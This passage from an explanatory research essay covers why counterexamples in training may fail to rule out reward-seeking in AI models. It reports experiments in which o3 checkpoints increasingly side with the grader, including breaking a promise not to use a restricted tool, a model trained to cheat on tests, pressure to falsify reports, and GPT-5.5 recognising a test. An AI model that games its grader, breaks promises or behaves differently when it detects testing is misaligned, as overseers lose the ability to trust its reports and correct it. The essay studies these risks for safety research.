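A developer who wants a net rate of 1% then needs 25,000 counterexamples if judges get 30% of them wrong, and 50,000 if they get 40% wrong. If judges get 50% wrong, no number of counterexamples helps, and above 50%, adding more teaches the model the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare situations that distinguish it from the proxy, and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

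A developer can't write targeted counterexamples to an unknown proxy, but can vary the training situations and hope that some of them contradict it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much variety this takes in a simplified linear model. The data come from several environments. The intended feature predicts the label in the same way in all of them, while the surface features shift. In the case they analyse most fully, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

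*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ<sup>2</sup>),

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input, *k* the number that make up the intended feature, *E* the number of environments and γ the size of the shifts between them.

Multiplying by *E* gives the total amount of data, which depends on γ but not on the number of environments. Ten environments need the same total as five with the same shifts, but doubling the size of the shifts cuts the total to a quarter. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the intended feature. The result also requires the environments to vary every surface feature, because if an unnoticed proxy agrees with the intended goal in every episode, even a million episodes can't distinguish the two.

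Training may fail even when there is enough data to identify the intended feature. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate amount of data but, under an assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can. These are worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary training faces the same barrier.

### Rules that fit every counterexample

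If the developer knows every proxy and the judges make no mistakes, a model that predicts what the grader will reward and acts on that prediction still gives the intended answer on every counterexample. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a reward-seeker. They define reward-seeking as how far a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A reward-seeker may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

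The effect of training data on the odds between two rules is

odds after training = odds before training × *P*(rewarded answers | intended goal) / *P*(rewarded answers | reward-seeking).

If both rules produce the rewarded answer every time, the fraction stays at 1 however many counterexamples are added. The bound from the maze experiments leads to the same conclusion. The less return a proxy loses on each distinguishing level, the larger the share of such levels needed to exclude it, and reward-seeking loses no return, so no share is large enough. Selecting levels by regret doesn't help either, because a competent reward-seeker has no regret on any of them.

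A reward-seeking model can lose reward by misjudging what the grader will score highly. But it can avoid the same loss next time by correcting its beliefs about the grader, without changing its goal of getting reward.

Judges' errors directly favour reward-seeking. If judges wrongly reward the proxy on 5% of 10,000 counterexamples, a reward-seeking model would earn reward on those 500 episodes and a model pursuing the intended goal would not, so they act as counterexamples to the intended goal. There are 50 times as many of them as the ten counterexamples that made RoBERTa-base switch on one task, but they make up only 0.05% of the million episodes, which is half the rate in the RoBERTa-base task.

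Other motivations share this advantage with reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find some similar motivations at least about as plausible, and that these motivations carry different risks.

A model might also fit the data with a conditional rule, behaving as intended in situations that resemble the counterexamples and following the proxy everywhere else. GPT-4o did something similar when it gave misaligned answers mainly to prompts in a code format.

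Cruz and colleagues may have found another case. All their counterexamples were surface-only, and in most tasks these did not reliably teach GPT-2 how to respond to intended-only prompts. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt in its training data, or may have learned the wrong feature. The clearest exception was the task based on ratings out of 10. Both features in that task were particular words at fixed places in the prompt, which probably made the intended one easier to identify.

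Adding intended-only counterexamples would close that gap, but the network could still learn a conditional rule that depends on something else, such as the subject of the conversation or whether anyone seems to be checking.

### Learning preferences

One reply to this argument is that although more than one rule always fits the data, networks don't choose among those rules at random. When researchers trained networks on the entries shared by two multiplication tables, for one pair of tables the networks learned only the table in which order makes no difference. If both fractions in the odds formula are equal, the outcome depends on the odds before training, so a model already strongly disposed towards the intended goal may keep it.

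*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly distinguishes two influences on which way of thinking results from training. Training selects a way of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its selection, and implicit priors also affect the result. The reply therefore changes the question from how many counterexamples are needed to whether training favours reward-seeking for some other reason.

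*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures such selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. The selection term is the covariance between a trait and success. If a share *p* of attempts show the trait and earn Δ more reward on average than the others, the covariance is

*p*(1 − *p*)Δ.

Suppose 10% of attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.05 more reward than the rest. The covariance between this reasoning and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045, so the reasoning becomes more common. The covariance is zero if the reasoning earns no extra reward or if no attempt contains it.

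The paper first tests the idea in a small simulation where reward depends only on an action's quality, but the trait correlates with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

When counterexamples are rewarded correctly, a reward-seeking model scores no better on them than an equally capable model with the intended goal. Any advantage must come from elsewhere, such as judges' errors or difficult tasks on which thinking about the grader helps.

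*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when such an advantage would be enough. The model divides attempts into those where the network reasons about reward and those where it uses a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and an improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Reasoning about what the grader will reward is useful in many environments, whereas a task-specific skill may work in only one.

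If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, adding enough environments makes it dominate, even from a low starting probability. The lower that probability, the more environments it takes. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is close to a straight line.

The model rests on assumptions that its creator calls unrealistic. For example, it assumes that improving a specific skill does nothing for attempts that reason about reward. One commenter objects that the model doesn't count the extra reasoning as a disadvantage, and notes that arithmetic skill also carries over well without being reward-seeking. A similar objection bears directly on how much data is needed, because the model compares reward-seeking with narrow skills, but a general disposition to do what the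 developer intends might carry over just as well.

Measurements could help settle such arguments. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework describes quantitatively how different training pressures make traits more or less common. They report that it held up in tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines, and they want such measurements to provide common ground for testing arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

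For a developer with 20 proxies to exclude, varied episodes are the best protection against the narrow ones. But if the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, varied episodes may also favour reward-seeking over narrow skills.

A developer could instead try to change what the model prefers, but the effects are hard to predict. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, considers removing a model's general knowledge of how graders work. If following a task's instructions literally still earned reward, the model might associate that habit with tasks in general instead of with automatically graded ones, and the habit could then spread to work that people judge. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

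### Do models side with their grader?

Researchers can separate reward-seeking from the intended goal by changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They wrote invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The styles included two equally correct ways of building a list.
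2. They wrote a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the rate at which the model uses that style when the grader prefers it, minus the rate when the grader prefers the opposite. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the users' preference. Documents about a single party had given unclear results, because a model could infer that the other parties shared that party's preference.

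The researchers applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could complete the task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this.

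| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports a similar pattern in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

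To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Another version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The results are good evidence that the later copies were more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, but the strength of the trend varied between tests. The copies also lacked the safety training that a developer would normally add before release. The researchers didn't vary the share of counterexamples in the reinforcement learning run, so the results don't show how behavior changes with that share.

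In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. Olmo 3 was trained differently from the original model, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains a model, but a single replication can't show which difference matters.

A developer can't simply turn these tests into counterexamples. If training rewards the model for siding with users, a reward-seeker can learn that the grader rewards this while still aiming for reward. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training against misbehaviour in general. They cite earlier research in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

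### The cost of checking

After training, the developer needs further conflict tests to check whether the counterexamples worked. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *f*, the developer needs *n* independent tests with no failures, where (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 5%, as for repeated training runs.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
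|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

Roughly 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Testing 20 proxies separately takes about 60,000 tests. If the developer wants 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, a standard correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the requirement to 5,989 tests per proxy, or about 120,000 in total. That is more than the 100,000 training counterexamples for one proxy at the highest rate in the budget.

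The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 tests by filling in 30 templates, and the model either passes or fails every test from a given template. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and if the model passes them all, the upper bound on the failure rate across templates is 9.5%. Judging errors also weaken the bound. If judges miss a fifth of failures, 3,000 independent tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 0.125% on the true failure rate.

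A low failure rate can still mean many failures in use. If a model handles 10 million tasks and the goals conflict in 1% of them, a failure rate of 0.1% on those tasks means about 100 failures.

Even that figure assumes that the conflicts a model meets in use resemble those in the tests. A model that follows the intended rule only in situations like the tests could pass all 3,000 and fail everywhere else. A reward-seeker could also pass by recognising the tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the users' preference as a test, and submitted code in the users' style.
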